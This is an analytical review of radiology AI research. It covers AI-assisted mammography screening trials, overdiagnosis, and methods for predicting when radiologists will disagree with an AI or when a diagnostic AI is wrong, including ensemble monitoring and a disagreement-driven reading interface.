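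MASAI also cannot be used to count independent disagreements, because radiologists in the AI group saw the score before reading and the AI did not analyse the control group's mammograms. ScreenTrustCAD can be used this way because its readers did not see the AI's results. In PRAIM, 3,140 control mammograms would have met the safety net's threshold, but their outcomes have not been examined. Comparing them with outcomes in the AI group would show how many of the 204 cancers ordinary double reading would have found without an alert.

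The choice of readers could also affect the results. In MASAI, radiologists rolled a die before each session to decide which group's mammograms to read, so the same 16 people worked on both groups and differences in skill are unlikely to explain the gains. But 14 of them had more than five years' experience in breast imaging, and only those with more than two years could do single readings. Less experienced radiologists might do worse alone, especially since they were the most easily misled by planted wrong suggestions. PRAIM included radiologists of all experience levels, but they chose when to use the AI. Adjusting for each reader separately instead of each pair gave a similar increase in detection, 19.0 percent.

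Both studies captured an early period of use. Lång and colleagues warn that evidence of safety could itself encourage over-reliance.

### Whether the extra cancers are overdiagnosis

Overdiagnosis means finding a cancer that would never have caused symptoms, so treating it can only do harm. The main concern is ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts and may never do so.

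Of the 76 extra cancers in MASAI, 23 were in situ. About half of these were high-grade, which makes them more likely to become dangerous, and the number of lowest-grade in situ cancers did not increase. Most of the extra invasive cancers were small and had not spread to the lymph nodes. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, written by an expert panel, concludes that these findings suggest real benefit rather than overdiagnosis.

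The case is weaker in PRAIM, where in situ cancers accounted for 0.6 of the 1.0 extra cancers detected per 1,000 women, and the rise in invasive cancers was not statistically significant. Detection of the least aggressive grade of invasive cancer rose by 30 percent, while detection of the most aggressive grade fell by 29 percent. PRAIM's researchers argue that finding in situ cancers early may prevent some invasive ones, but only longer follow-up can establish whether it does.

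Useful early detection should find small, node-negative cancers, but some of these may be harmless. Later screening rounds can help distinguish early detection from overdiagnosis. Fewer cancers should turn up in the AI group at later screens if MASAI's 65 or so unmatched cancers were found early, but not if they were overdiagnosed.

### Countries where one radiologist reads

In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so reducing the number of readings would mean leaving some mammograms to the AI alone. PRAIM's researchers calculated that if nobody had read the normal-tagged mammograms in the AI group, screening would have missed 20 of 1,679 cancers, and the adjusted recall rate would have been 15 percent lower than in the control group. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes a Norwegian simulation in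 which radiologists read only the examinations that the AI rated high-risk. This cut human reading by about 70 percent and missed 2.7 percent of screen-detected cancers.

Both results come from programmes with double reading, and neither tested the procedure on patients. AuntMinnie's *AI interpretation leads to high NPV, recall rates in breast imaging* describes a US study in which nearly all the mammograms that an AI classified as negative were cancer-free, but using the AI alone would have almost doubled the recall rate. Radiologists would therefore still have to read the mammograms it flagged.

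MASAI offers some support for single reading with AI, since 92 percent of the mammograms in the AI group at the interim analysis were read by only one radiologist. But two radiologists still read the mammograms most likely to show cancer, and the trial had no group in which every mammogram was read by only one radiologist.

The German safety net is easier to transfer because it needs only one radiologist and an AI. Without a consensus meeting, though, every accepted alert would lead to a recall unless the radiologist had another way to check it. At PRAIM's rates, recalls would rise from 541 to 1,077. If the extra recalls found no more cancers, the share of recalled women with cancer would fall from 38 to 19 percent. A radiologist working alone might accept fewer alerts to avoid this, and could then miss some cancers that the safety net found in Germany.

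## Methods for predicting disagreement and error

The risk scores in breast screening estimate how likely a woman is to have cancer, not how likely a radiologist or an AI is to be wrong about her. A very high score can come from an obvious cancer that no reader would miss. Researchers have built other models to predict which scans will lead to disagreement or error, so that hospitals can give those scans more attention.

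### Three things a model can predict

A model can learn to predict whether experts will disagree with one another, whether a reader will disagree with the AI, or whether the AI is wrong. These predictions require different training data and different responses.

| What the model predicts | Training label | Typical inputs | What a high score should trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts will disagree with one another | How much several experts' independent answers for the same scan differ | The image, sometimes the clinical history | A second opinion |
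| A reader will disagree with the AI | Whether the reader's answer matched the AI output | The image, the AI output and ideally the reader's identity | A closer look at the disputed finding before the reader signs |
| The AI is wrong | Whether the AI output matched the reference standard | The AI output, patient features, other models' outputs | A reading that does not rely on the AI |

Using a prediction of disagreement as a prediction of AI error can do harm. In the earlier hypothetical example of 1,000 scans, the radiologist and the AI disagreed on 132, and the AI was wrong on 101. A perfect predictor of disagreement would flag all 132. These include 90 of the AI's errors, but also 42 scans on which the AI was right and the radiologist wrong. If the hospital treated each flag as a warning about the AI, it would tell the radiologist to ignore the AI on those 42 scans, where its advice was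 most useful. The predictor would also miss the 11 errors that the radiologist and the AI shared.

Disagreement among experts is also different from AI error. An AI can correctly read a scan that experts disagree about, and it can misread one that they all find easy, for example by mistaking a skin fold for the edge of a collapsed lung.

### Predicting when experts will disagree

In *Direct Uncertainty Prediction for Medical Second Opinions*, Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019) trained models to identify patients whose diagnosis doctors would disagree on. They used photographs of the retina, but the paper also cites a study of tuberculosis diagnosis in which radiologists disagreed with colleagues 25 percent of the time and with themselves 20 percent.

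One of their measures of disagreement is the chance that two answers drawn at random from the doctors' answers for an image will differ:

disagreement = 1 − sum of the squared shares of each answer

If two of three doctors grade an image as mild disease and the third grades it as moderate, the disagreement is 1 − (2/3)² − (1/3)², or 0.44. If all three give the same grade, it is zero. A second measure, the variance, gives more weight to grades that are far apart.

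Disagreement is usually predicted by training a classifier to predict the diagnosis, then calculating disagreement from its output probabilities. Direct uncertainty prediction instead trains a model on doctors' actual disagreement, without predicting the diagnosis.

#### Why a classifier can overstate disagreement

Suppose a group of images look alike to the classifier. For half of the patients, every expert says the disease is present, and for the other half, every expert says it is absent, perhaps because the experts also know the patients' histories. The classifier gives each image a 50 percent probability of disease. The formula then gives a disagreement of 1 − 0.5² − 0.5², or 0.50, even though the experts agree about every patient. A model trained directly on disagreement predicts zero, because similar images in its training data all had zero disagreement.

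If the experts had instead been evenly split on every patient, the classifier would still output 50 percent. A 50 percent output can therefore mean either that the experts disagree about each patient or that they agree on each one but the classifier can't tell the positive cases from the negative ones.

Raghu and colleagues prove this in general for measures like the two above. Doctors know everything about a patient that the model sees, plus some information hidden from it. The two methods then estimate:

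direct prediction = average disagreement among patients who look alike to the model

classifier = disagreement calculated from the average of the doctors' answers for those patients

The direct estimate is correct on average. The classifier's estimate is too high, because pooling patients with different answers adds apparent disagreement (mathematically, the measures are concave, so Jensen's inequality applies). For the first measure, the average excess is

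bias = average over images of [sum over diagnoses of the variance, among patients who look alike to the model, of the share of doctors giving that diagnosis]

In the example, all experts say "present" for half the patients and none do for the rest, so the share who say "present" has a variance of 0.25. The share who say "absent" has the same variance. The two variances add up to 0.50, which is all of the disagreement in the classifier's output.

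The bias is larger for images where hidden information matters more, so a classifier can rank an image on which doctors agree above one on which they disagree. A bias that was the same for every image would not change the ranking.

#### How much direct prediction helps

The experiments compared the two methods by AUC, here for telling cases with high disagreement from cases with low disagreement.

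| Test | Best classifier | Best direct model |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated data with hidden information (three versions) | 0.56 to 0.69 | 0.63 to 0.75 |
| Blurred images of house numbers | 0.758 | 0.880 |
| Blurred images of objects and animals | 0.791 | 0.853 |
| Doctors disagree about a retinal photograph | 0.766 | 0.781 |
| Doctors' grades for a photograph have high variance | 0.706 | 0.748 |

The gains were largest for the blurred images, for which the researchers simulated labels that became less reliable as the blur increased. Nothing was hidden from the model in that test, so the theorem doesn't explain the result. Training a model on the quantity of interest seems to help for other reasons too.

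The gains on real medical data were smaller. The photographs were graded from 1 to 5 for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, and patients with grade 3 or above need a specialist. A standard classifier scored 0.734 at predicting disagreement. Retraining its final layers on photographs with several grades each and then calibrating it raised the score to 0.766, which closed about two-thirds of the gap to the direct model's 0.781. The same changes did not help it predict variance.

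Most photographs were graded only one to three times, which makes the labels unreliable. If a photograph would split doctors evenly between two grades, two doctors chosen at random will still agree half the time. When they agree, the model is trained to treat the photograph as uncontroversial.

Raghu and colleagues also tested the models on a smaller set with better labels. Each photograph typically had more than ten grades from individual specialists, plus a consensus grade that three doctors reached by discussion. The best direct model predicted when the specialists' majority grade would differ from the consensus with an AUC of 0.810, compared with 0.790 for the best classifier. When the majority saw no disease, the AUCs were 0.846 and 0.813. These patients may benefit most from a second opinion, since most doctors would have sent them home.

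The models could also rank photographs by how far an individual doctor's grade was likely to be from the consensus. On average, the direct models ranked them about as well as the grades of five doctors did, and the classifiers about as well as the grades of four. The rankings based on doctors' grades also used the consensus grade, which the models didn't have. The researchers did not test whether sending the top-ranked patients for a second opinion improved their diagnoses.

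### Models of individual radiologists

A model could in principle predict when a particular radiologist will disagree with an AI by learning that radiologist's habits, such as dismissing small nodules or distrusting flags near the heart. A search of arXiv and PubMed found no published model trained to predict an individual radiologist's overrides. In the closest work, *AI-clinician collaboration via disagreement prediction* (2023), Sanchez, Alford and colleagues built a decision pipeline around predicted disagreement between radiologists and an AI.

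*Reproducing RECIST lesion selection via machine learning* models a different choice that radiologists make. RECIST, a set of rules for tracking whether tumours shrink during treatment, requires them to pick a few tumours to measure. The models successfully predicted these choices, mostly from a tumour's size and how it ranked among the patient's tumours. Radiologists still disagreed substantially with each other about which tumours to choose, and the researchers did not study how radiologists responded to AI advice.

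Knowing which radiologist is reading a scan may not help much in predicting whether AI will change their assessment. *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists’ Trust* analysed 140 assessments of lung CT scans that radiologists could revise after seeing an AI's results. Differences between radiologists accounted for about 3 percent of the variation in whether they changed which nodules they reported, 7 percent for follow-up advice and 20 percent for the estimated probability of cancer. The remaining variation came from other sources, such as the scan, the AI output or chance. These estimates are imprecise because changes were rare. Radiologists changed their follow-up advice only 12 times.

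A model trained on a single radiologist would also have little data. At the eight hospital sites with embolism software, the average radiologist read about ten embolism scans a month, which implies roughly four overrides a year. Some of those overrides would also be inconsistent if radiologists contradict themselves as often as they did in the tuberculosis study. It would be more practical to train one model on all radiologists and adjust it slightly for each person as their overrides accumulate.

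### Predicting when a chest X-ray model is wrong

In *CheXbreak*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2021) tried to predict the errors of ten leading models from a public competition in reading chest X-rays. Each model gave a probability for five findings, including an enlarged heart and fluid around the lungs. The researchers chose a threshold for each finding to turn the probabilities into yes/no answers, then compared the answers with radiologists' labels for 700 imaging studies. They also trained a second set of models to predict which answers were wrong.

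| Information used to predict errors | Mean AUC |
|---|---|
| Patient's age and sex, and the views taken | 0.60 |
| Distance between the model's probability and the threshold | 0.75 |
| Patient features and the model's probability for the finding | 0.88 |
| Patient features and the model's probabilities for all five findings | 0.88 |

Patient features alone predicted errors only slightly better than chance. Age was a statistically significant predictor in 24 of the 50 combinations of model and finding, but its average effect was too uncertain to show a general trend. The presence of medical devices such as tubes also predicted errors for some models. But Chen and colleagues took this information from radiologists' labels, so a hospital would not have it in this form until someone had read the X-ray.

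The model's probability was far more useful. Distance from the threshold worked less well, possibly because it treats positive and negative answers alike, although one kind may be wrong much more often. The AUC of the third method ranged from 0.79 for atelectasis (a collapsed area of lung) to 0.96 for consolidation (air spaces filled with fluid or other material).

#### Why flipping the suspect answers barely helped

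Although the second model identified errors well, reversing the answers it flagged improved the results only slightly. Chen and colleagues measured the change in F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines sensitivity with positive predictive value. With the third method, F1 rose by 0.008 for consolidation and by 0.002 on average across the five findings. With the fourth, it rose by 0.003 for oedema (fluid in the lungs), and the average change was not significant.

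The high AUC is misleading because a predictor can achieve it without distinguishing false flags from correct ones. In the hypothetical example of 1,000 scans, 98 of the AI's 101 errors were false alarms. A predictor that labeled every flag an error and every other answer correct would have an AUC of about 0.98. Reversing the answers it labeled as errors would remove every flag. Accuracy would rise from 89.9 to 98.0 percent, but the AI would miss all 20 patients with the disease.

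To avoid this, Chen and colleagues flipped answers only if flipping them in the training data corrected more errors than it created and did not increase errors among patients who had the finding. They prove that F1 cannot fall on the data used to check this rule, but it can fall on new patients.

Chen and colleagues also suggest using the predictions to ask a radiologist to verify doubtful answers, which is safer than reversing those answers automatically. But if the warnings mostly appeared on positive answers, radiologists might learn to dismiss the AI's positive answers, including the correct ones. In addition, 200 of the 700 studies were used during the development of the competition models, and Chen and colleagues did not test their error predictors on X-rays from elsewhere.

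### Checking a commercial product against five other models

Hospitals often can't use a product's probabilities to predict its errors, because the product may show only a yes/no answer. Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, designed the Ensembled Monitoring Model (EMM) for such products. It needs no access to their internal workings. They tested it on FDA-cleared software that detects bleeding inside the skull:

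1. The commercial product analyses a head CT and reports whether there is a bleed.
2. Five other neural networks, which the researchers trained on 18,370 public scans, independently analyse the same CT and give their own yes/no answers.
3. EMM counts how many of the five match the product.
4. The count sets a confidence level, which depends on whether the product reported a bleed.
5. The confidence level suggests an action. When confidence is lower than usual, the radiologist should set the product's answer aside and review the scan in more detail.

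| Networks that match the product | Confidence if the product reports a bleed | Confidence if the product reports no bleed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Increased | Increased |
| 3 or 4 | Similar | Similar |
| 1 or 2 | Decreased | Similar |
| 0 | Decreased | Decreased |

EMM lowers confidence in a negative answer only when all five networks contradict it, but three are enough for a positive answer. Fang and colleagues set these thresholds using radiologists' advice and the product's accuracy at each level of agreement. If they measured that accuracy on the test scans, the results will look somewhat better than they would on new scans.

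#### Results on 2,919 head CTs

| | Product right | Product wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five networks match the product | 1,479 | 138 | 91% |
| At least one network differs | 848 | 454 | 65% |

Agreement was therefore a useful guide to the product's accuracy. The networks mostly agreed on large bleeds and clearly normal brains, and disagreed more on small bleeds and on things that look like blood on CT, such as calcium deposits. EMM gave similar results when the researchers used it to monitor an open-source bleeding detector.

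When all five networks agreed with the product, it was right 97 percent of the time if it reported a bleed, but only 88 percent if it reported none. The product missed the bleed in 532 of the 1,315 scans that had one, and all five networks also missed it in 117 of those. (The paper's case counts add up to 1,315 only if "positive" and "negative" refer to the product's answers.) Nearly half of these patients had a bleed, so negative answers would be more reliable in most hospitals, where bleeds are less common.

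#### How the benefit depends on prevalence

Fang and colleagues resampled the data to represent groups in which 30, 15 or 5 percent of patients had a bleed. They counted a review as a false alarm if the product's answer had been right. For negative answers, reviewing low-confidence scans improved accuracy by 3.4, 1.4 and 0.41 percent at the three prevalences, while false alarms rose from 1.1 to 1.3 to 1.4 percent. They concluded that the benefit outweighed the false alarms at all three prevalences for positive answers, but only at 30 percent prevalence for negative answers.

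Those percentages are hard to compare because they appear to have different denominators. Converting them to approximate numbers per 1,000 scans makes the trade-off clearer:

| Per 1,000 scans | 30% with a bleed | 15% with a bleed | 5% with a bleed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed bleeds that review would correct | 23 of 121 | 11 of 61 | 4 of 20 |
| Unnecessary reviews of negative answers | 11 | 13 | 14 |
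| False flags that review would correct | 8 of 26 | 10 of 32 | 11 of 36 |
| Unnecessary reviews of positive answers | 8.9 | 4.5 | 1.4 |

At 5 percent prevalence, most hospitals would probably accept 14 unnecessary reviews to catch 4 missed bleeds. The tradeoff would be poor only if an unnecessary review mattered about as much as a missed bleed.

But all of these figures depend on the assumption that radiologists read every low-confidence scan correctly, and no radiologists took part in the test. The figures also measure the improvement over the product working alone, whereas in practice a radiologist reads every scan and would have noticed some of the bleeds it missed without a warning. A trial would have to compare radiologists using the product with and without EMM.

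### Three zones for mammograms

At the RSNA conference in 2026, Manisha Bahl of Massachusetts General Hospital and her colleagues presented a framework for deciding when radiologists should rely on AI for mammograms. Hall (2026) reports in *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* that the framework sorts AI results into three zones. Positive results are reliable in the rule-in zone, and negative results are reliable in the rule-out zone. In the uncertain zone, radiologists are meant to rely on their own judgment.

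| | Without AI | With standard AI | With the three-zone framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 61.7% | 73.3% | 95% (93% in the article's summary) |
| Negative predictive value | 66.4% | 71.1% | 94.6% |

The article gives the framework's sensitivity as 95 percent in one place and 93 percent in another, and 95 is more likely to be correct. Negative predictive value depends on sensitivity, specificity and prevalence, and prevalence should be the same in all three conditions. To match the reported negative predictive values, specificity with the framework would have to be about 1.16 times specificity without AI if sensitivity was 95 percent, but 1.62 times if it was 93 percent. An increase as large as 1.62 times is hard to reconcile with the report that specificity did not differ significantly, and it is impossible if specificity without AI was above 62 percent, because specificity with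 the framework would then exceed 100 percent. This check is rough because the published figures may be averages across readers.

Even the lower figure would be a large improvement, but this is a conference result, and Hall doesn't give the number of readers or mammograms. The overall AUC did not differ significantly between conditions, which is surprising if sensitivity rose so much at similar specificity, and may mean the study was small. About a third of the mammograms that unaided readers called negative showed cancer, so cancer was far more common than in screening. Bahl said the framework needs larger reader studies and tests in different screening populations.

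Other research also suggests that an AI's uncertainty can identify its less reliable results. In a Dutch screening study described by RSNA, an AI had an AUC of 0.96 on mammograms with certain results and 0.87 on those with uncertain results. Younger women with dense breasts were more likely to get an uncertain result. *AI guided hybrid reading maintains mammography accuracy* reports that simple measures of uncertainty separated the two groups of mammograms at least as well as more demanding ones, although all the data came from one screening unit and one manufacturer's machines.

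Like direct uncertainty prediction, *TRUST* (2026) trains a model for the decision it will support. It builds the criterion for safely dismissing a mammogram into training, instead of setting a threshold on an existing cancer score.

### When the models make the same mistakes

A second model can reveal an error only if it doesn't make the same one. If the five EMM networks had made their mistakes independently, all five would have missed only about 17 of the 532 bleeds that the product missed, even if each network had missed half of them. All five actually missed 117, because small, faint bleeds were hard for several of the networks to detect.

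Shared training data could make this worse. The product's manufacturer does not disclose its training data, so Fang and colleagues could not rule out that the product had learned from the same public scans as their networks. In their tests, EMM generally got better at detecting errors as the number of networks rose from one to five, though one of the two measures for the commercial product levelled off after four. Extra networks still can't reveal an error that they all share with the product.

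Unanimous agreement could also make radiologists less careful. In Taib's experiment, experienced readers missed more cancers when the AI had not marked them, and a message that five other models agreed might strengthen this effect. Fang and colleagues warn that such agreement could give doctors false confidence. EMM could reduce this risk by showing only its low-confidence warnings, though radiologists might then find it reassuring when no warning appears.

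The benefit also depends on how much the AI's errors overlap with the radiologist's. *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics* (2026) calculates the performance of a radiologist working with an AI from the accuracy of each and the correlation between their scores. Two equally accurate products can therefore help the same radiologist by different amounts. A hospital choosing a monitor would need to know how often it catches errors that the hospital's radiologists miss, which testing the monitor alone can't measure.

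### When patients, software or readers change

A predictor of disagreement or error can become inaccurate after a hospital installs new scanners, treats different patients or updates its AI. Stanford Medicine's *New AI Monitoring Method Helps Convey When to Trust AI Predictions* suggests that EMM could help detect this drift. If the networks usually confirm 55 percent of the product's answers unanimously and the rate drops to 40 percent, the hospital can investigate without waiting for confirmed diagnoses.

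A drop in agreement would not show whether the product or the networks had become less accurate. If a new scanner made small bleeds harder to see for all six models, agreement might stay the same while more bleeds went undetected. Hospitals would still need to check a sample of scans against a reference standard. The policy brief *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026) recommends that policymakers consider requiring vendors to provide monitoring once their products are in use. EMM's developers are among the brief's authors.

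Radiologists' behaviour changes over time too. At the embolism sites, a model trained on the first year's rejected flags would have predicted a rejection rate for the second year more than twice the actual rate, even if the patients and the AI had stayed the same.

### Training on decisions that the AI has already influenced

Overrides are attractive as training data because hospitals collect them at no extra cost. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026) argues that each override is an expert's stated preference for one action over another, and that developers could use these preferences to improve clinical AI, much as they use human preferences to train chatbots. It cites a review in which clinicians overrode 46 to 96 percent of medication alerts, a rate that would supply many examples.

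But an override doesn't show whether the clinician was right. Experts sided with the AI in most of the disagreements in Utrecht, and with the radiologist in nearly all of the disagreements over lung nodules in Massachusetts. A model trained to treat every override as an AI error would therefore learn from mostly wrong labels in Utrecht and mostly correct ones in Massachusetts.

An override may not reflect a lasting disagreement about a patient. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues looked at patients who had another scan after a radiologist rejected the AI's flag. In none of the second scans did the AI raise a flag that a radiologist rejected. There were only about 26 of these patients, and clots can form or dissolve between scans.

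Decisions without an override are also unreliable labels, because the radiologist may have agreed with the AI only after seeing its answer. In the hypothetical example, a model trained on the final reports would learn to predict agreement on the 80 scans where the radiologist switched to the AI's answer, although at least 38 of those switches were mistakes.

AI can also make experts seem to agree more than they would without it. When Pauling and colleagues showed seven radiologists the same AI output for children's X-rays, the radiologists' agreement with one another rose from 0.52 to 0.74 per examination, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Most of the individual changes were correct, so much of the added agreement probably came from better readings. But a model trained on the AI-assisted readings to predict disagreement among experts would underestimate how difficult the X-rays were for radiologists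 without AI. The influence was weaker in Singapore, where Goh and colleagues found that consultants' agreement with the AI rose from a kappa of 0.66 to 0.71 when they could see its output, a change that was not statistically significant.

Using the predictions can further distort later training data. Suppose radiologists see a prediction that they are unlikely to disagree with the AI on a certain kind of scan, so they check those scans less carefully and override the AI less often. The next version of the model, trained on those decisions, will then predict even less disagreement.

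A hospital could break this cycle by using sequential reading for a random sample of scans. If disagreement is rare, the sample would need to be large. At the rate in Utrecht, 1,000 scans would include about 29 disagreements.

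## Using predicted disagreement to direct a radiologist's attention

Sanchez and colleagues designed a reading interface that predicts whether the radiologist will disagree with the AI about each finding. If it predicts disagreement, it puts the finding at the top of the screen; otherwise, it adds what the AI detected straight to the report. The researchers used records from a hospital in Vietnam to estimate how much work this would save or create, but no radiologist used the interface in the study.

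### Records of a chest X-ray tool in Vietnam

The records come from DrAid, a program that checks chest X-rays for 21 findings. Radiologists using it see the X-ray, the patient's history, the findings the AI detected and the image region linked to each one. They can add the AI's findings to the report, search for other findings or ask for a second opinion.

Sanchez and colleagues sampled 10,569 patients whose X-rays radiologists at Nam Dinh Hospital had read with DrAid between October 2019 and February 2022. They removed 794 patients who had no radiologist labels, leaving 9,775. They accepted only X-rays read by the ten radiologists who had used DrAid most, but one radiologist labelled more than 99 percent of these X-rays, so the data mostly show how that radiologist differed from DrAid.

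A disagreement meant that the AI output and the final report differed on whether a finding was present. The radiologist could see the AI output, so these disagreements are overrides rather than differences between independent readings. The comparison ignored location, so the AI output and the report counted as agreeing on a nodule even if they referred to different spots. Some disagreements may not have been differences of opinion. The AI and the report differed about lung scars on 15.4 percent of X-rays, nearly always because the AI detected a scar that the report didn't mention. The radiologist may have seen the scar and thought it not worth reporting.

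The paper reports average disagreement as 6.5 percent in the text but 5.34 percent in the table of findings. The table's figure is the correct average of the 20 rates it lists. The 6.5 may have come from the wrong column, since the table also gives an average prevalence of 6.54 percent, but that wouldn't explain the text's median of 2.6 percent, which matches neither column.

Both figures are averages per finding, so disagreement would seem more common to a radiologist reading a whole X-ray. Across 20 findings, a rate of 5.34 percent adds up to about one disagreement per X-ray. The disagreement rate for a rare finding can also be low even if the AI misses every case. DrAid detected none of the roughly ten pneumonias the radiologist reported, yet the disagreement rate for pneumonia was only 0.1 percent.

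### Four components and four places on the screen

The proposed system has four components:

- The diagnostic model (here DrAid) decides whether each finding is present.
- The disagreement model predicts whether the radiologist will agree with that output.
- The clinical significance category separates urgent findings from less urgent ones. Experts helped assign each finding a fixed label.
- The prediction quality model rates how far to trust the AI output, for example as high or low quality.

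The first three determine where a finding appears:

| Category | Findings it contains | What the radiologist does |
|---|---|---|
| Review Required | High significance, disagreement predicted | Must answer yes or no before submitting the report |
| Quick Access | Low significance, disagreement predicted | Looks at the finding and can add it |
| Automatic Inclusion | AI detected it, agreement predicted | Can remove it from the report |
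| Searchable | AI did not detect it, agreement predicted | Has to search for it to add it |

The prediction quality model is used after the radiologist has decided. If the radiologist contradicts the AI about a highly significant finding and the quality model rates the AI's output as reliable, the system requests a second opinion. If the quality model doesn't rate the output as reliable, the radiologist's decision stands.

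### Following a collapsed lung through the system

If the AI detects a pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) and the system predicts that the radiologist will agree, the report already includes the finding when the radiologist starts. A radiologist who agrees doesn't need to do anything. If the radiologist disagrees and removes the finding, the case goes to a second reader when the quality model rates the AI as reliable.

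If the AI detects no pneumothorax and the system predicts that the radiologist will agree, pneumothorax doesn't appear on the screen. A radiologist who sees one has to search for the term and add it, and adding it may trigger a second opinion.

If the system predicts that the radiologist will disagree with the AI about pneumothorax, it lists pneumothorax under Review Required, whatever the AI's answer was. In the paper's example, a patient arrives with chest pain after a car accident. The AI has missed a pneumothorax, but the system predicts that the radiologist will see it and flags it for review. The radiologist looks, confirms it and adds it to the report.

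The fourth path, Quick Access, would apply if the hospital classed the pneumothorax as less urgent, perhaps because it was small and doctors already knew about it. Sanchez and colleagues used fixed urgency labels in their calculations but accept that urgency depends on why the doctor ordered the X-ray.

The designers hid the AI's answer when they expected disagreement, so that it would not bias the radiologist. But in their example, the radiologist uses the Quick Access section to open the region the AI marked as a medical device, which reveals that the AI detected one. To prevent this, the design would also have to hide the marked regions, at least until the radiologist had answered.

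The second reader would see a question, such as whether this patient has a pneumothorax, but neither of the earlier answers. The safety net in German breast screening also prompted radiologists to reconsider, but it responded to actual disagreements rather than predicting them.

### How the researchers calculated the workload

Sanchez and colleagues gave each action a number of points:

| Action | Points |
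|---|---|
| Considering a Searchable finding | 1 |
| Checking an automatically included finding | 1.5 |
| Checking a Quick Access finding | 3.5 |
| Checking a Review Required finding | 4 |
| Clicking yes, no, add or remove | 1 |
| Searching for a finding by name | 4 |

The designers compared the total with that of a simpler interface, which lists everything the AI detected under Quick Access and leaves the rest Searchable. They chose the points so that an average X-ray would total about 30 points in the simpler interface, which they expected to equal about 30 seconds. The points represent how the designers would like radiologists to divide their attention and are not based on timings.

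The saving comes from findings that the AI and the radiologist both consider present. Each one takes 4.5 points in the simpler interface (3.5 to check it and 1 to add it), compared with 1.5 with automatic inclusion.

The extra work comes mainly from false alerts, when the system predicts a disagreement that doesn't occur. A finding that the radiologist and the AI both consider absent normally counts as 1 point of work. If the finding is highly significant and the system raises a false alert, it counts as 5 points, because the radiologist has to check it and click an answer. Most findings are absent in most patients, so even a low false-alert rate produces many false alerts.

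The researchers did not build a disagreement model. For each finding, a computer in effect tossed a weighted coin. By default, it raised an alert for 80 percent of the real disagreements and for 3 percent of the agreements. A second weighted coin stood in for the prediction quality model and sent 5 percent of disagreements about significant findings for a second opinion. The researchers then changed one setting at a time:

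| Setting | Change in workload |
|---|---|
| Default settings | −4.8% |
| False alerts on 1% of agreements | −9.55% |
| False alerts on 10% of agreements | +12.04% |
| Alerts for 30% of disagreements | −7.8% |
| Alerts for 95% of disagreements | −3.5% |
| Second opinion on every significant disagreement | +6.67% |

The false-alert rate matters most. In the fourth and fifth rows, a model that misses most disagreements saves more work than one that finds nearly all of them, because every disagreement a model finds takes up the radiologist's attention. A hospital therefore shouldn't judge the system by workload alone. It would also need to know how many errors the alerts prevented, which these data can't show because they have no reference standard.

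The margins of error, about 0.2 percentage points at the default settings, reflect only chance variation between simulations. The point values assigned to findings are a much larger source of uncertainty. Based on the table of findings, the system would automatically include about one finding per X-ray. If radiologists checked it as carefully as a Quick Access finding, it would count for 3.5 points instead of 1.5. Those 2 extra points, on a baseline of about 30, would cancel the whole saving. So the predicted saving depends on radiologists checking automatically included findings less carefully than Quick Access findings.

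Sanchez and colleagues advise repeating the calculation on local data before using the system elsewhere. In their records, common findings tended to have more disagreements and more AI false positives, so they could not tell which of these affected the workload.

### How often an alert would be right

A model that predicts disagreement can seem accurate and still raise many false alerts. At the 6.5 percent disagreement rate given in the text, radiologists would disagree with 65 of 1,000 AI outputs. A model that detected 80 percent of these disagreements would raise 52 correct alerts. At a false-positive rate of 3 percent, it would also raise 28 false alerts, so 65 percent of its alerts would be correct. At a false-positive rate of 10 percent, it would raise 94 false alerts, and only 36 percent of its alerts would be correct. With the table's disagreement rate of 5.34 percent, these shares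 fall to 60 and 31 percent.

The average hides large differences between findings:

| Finding | Disagreement rate | Alerts that are right, 3% false positives | Alerts that are right, 10% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung scar | 15.35% | 83% | 59% |
| Tuberculosis | 4.16% | 54% | 26% |
| Fracture | 1.68% | 31% | 12% |
| Pneumothorax | 1.20% | 24% | 9% |

The alerts would be most reliable for old scars, which seldom need urgent treatment. For pneumothorax, about three in four alerts would be false even at the default settings, and the radiologist would have to respond to every alert before submitting the report. A real disagreement model might do better on pneumothorax than on scars, but the simulation used the same error rates for every finding.

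The reliability of alerts would also change as radiologists got used to the AI. Suppose a disagreement model had detected 80 percent of the rejected flags at the embolism sites, with a 10 percent false-positive rate. As the rejection rate that Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues measured fell from 30 to 12 percent, the share of the model's alerts that were correct would have fallen from 77 to 52 percent, even though the model had not changed.

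An alert that correctly predicts disagreement may still not be useful. In *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026) analysed 93,326 chest X-rays that family doctors and other primary care services had requested at five English hospital trusts. The AI and the radiology report disagreed about at least one finding on 30.3 percent of them. Experts reviewed 26,505 of these X-rays and found nothing that needed action in 81 percent. (The abstract says 23.9 percent had actionable findings, but that includes 1,756 X-rays that nobody reviewed. Without them, the figure is 18.8 percent.) A model that predicted disagreement perfectly would have raised an alert on nearly a third of all the X-rays in the study, mostly to no benefit.

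### When the radiologist and the AI make the same mistake

The most serious objection to automatic inclusion is that a radiologist can agree with the AI when it is wrong. In the hypothetical example of 1,000 scans, a perfect disagreement model would predict agreement on all 11 shared errors, so the system would add the ten false alarms to the report and leave the one missed disease under Searchable. The second-opinion rule would not catch these errors, because it applies only when the radiologist contradicts the AI.

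False alerts from a less accurate disagreement model would catch a few of these errors by luck, and making the model more accurate would remove even that protection.

Automatic inclusion could also create new shared errors. In the simpler interface, a false finding enters the report only if the radiologist adds it, whereas with automatic inclusion it stays in the report unless the radiologist notices and removes it. An unnoticed error would then appear in the hospital's records as agreement.

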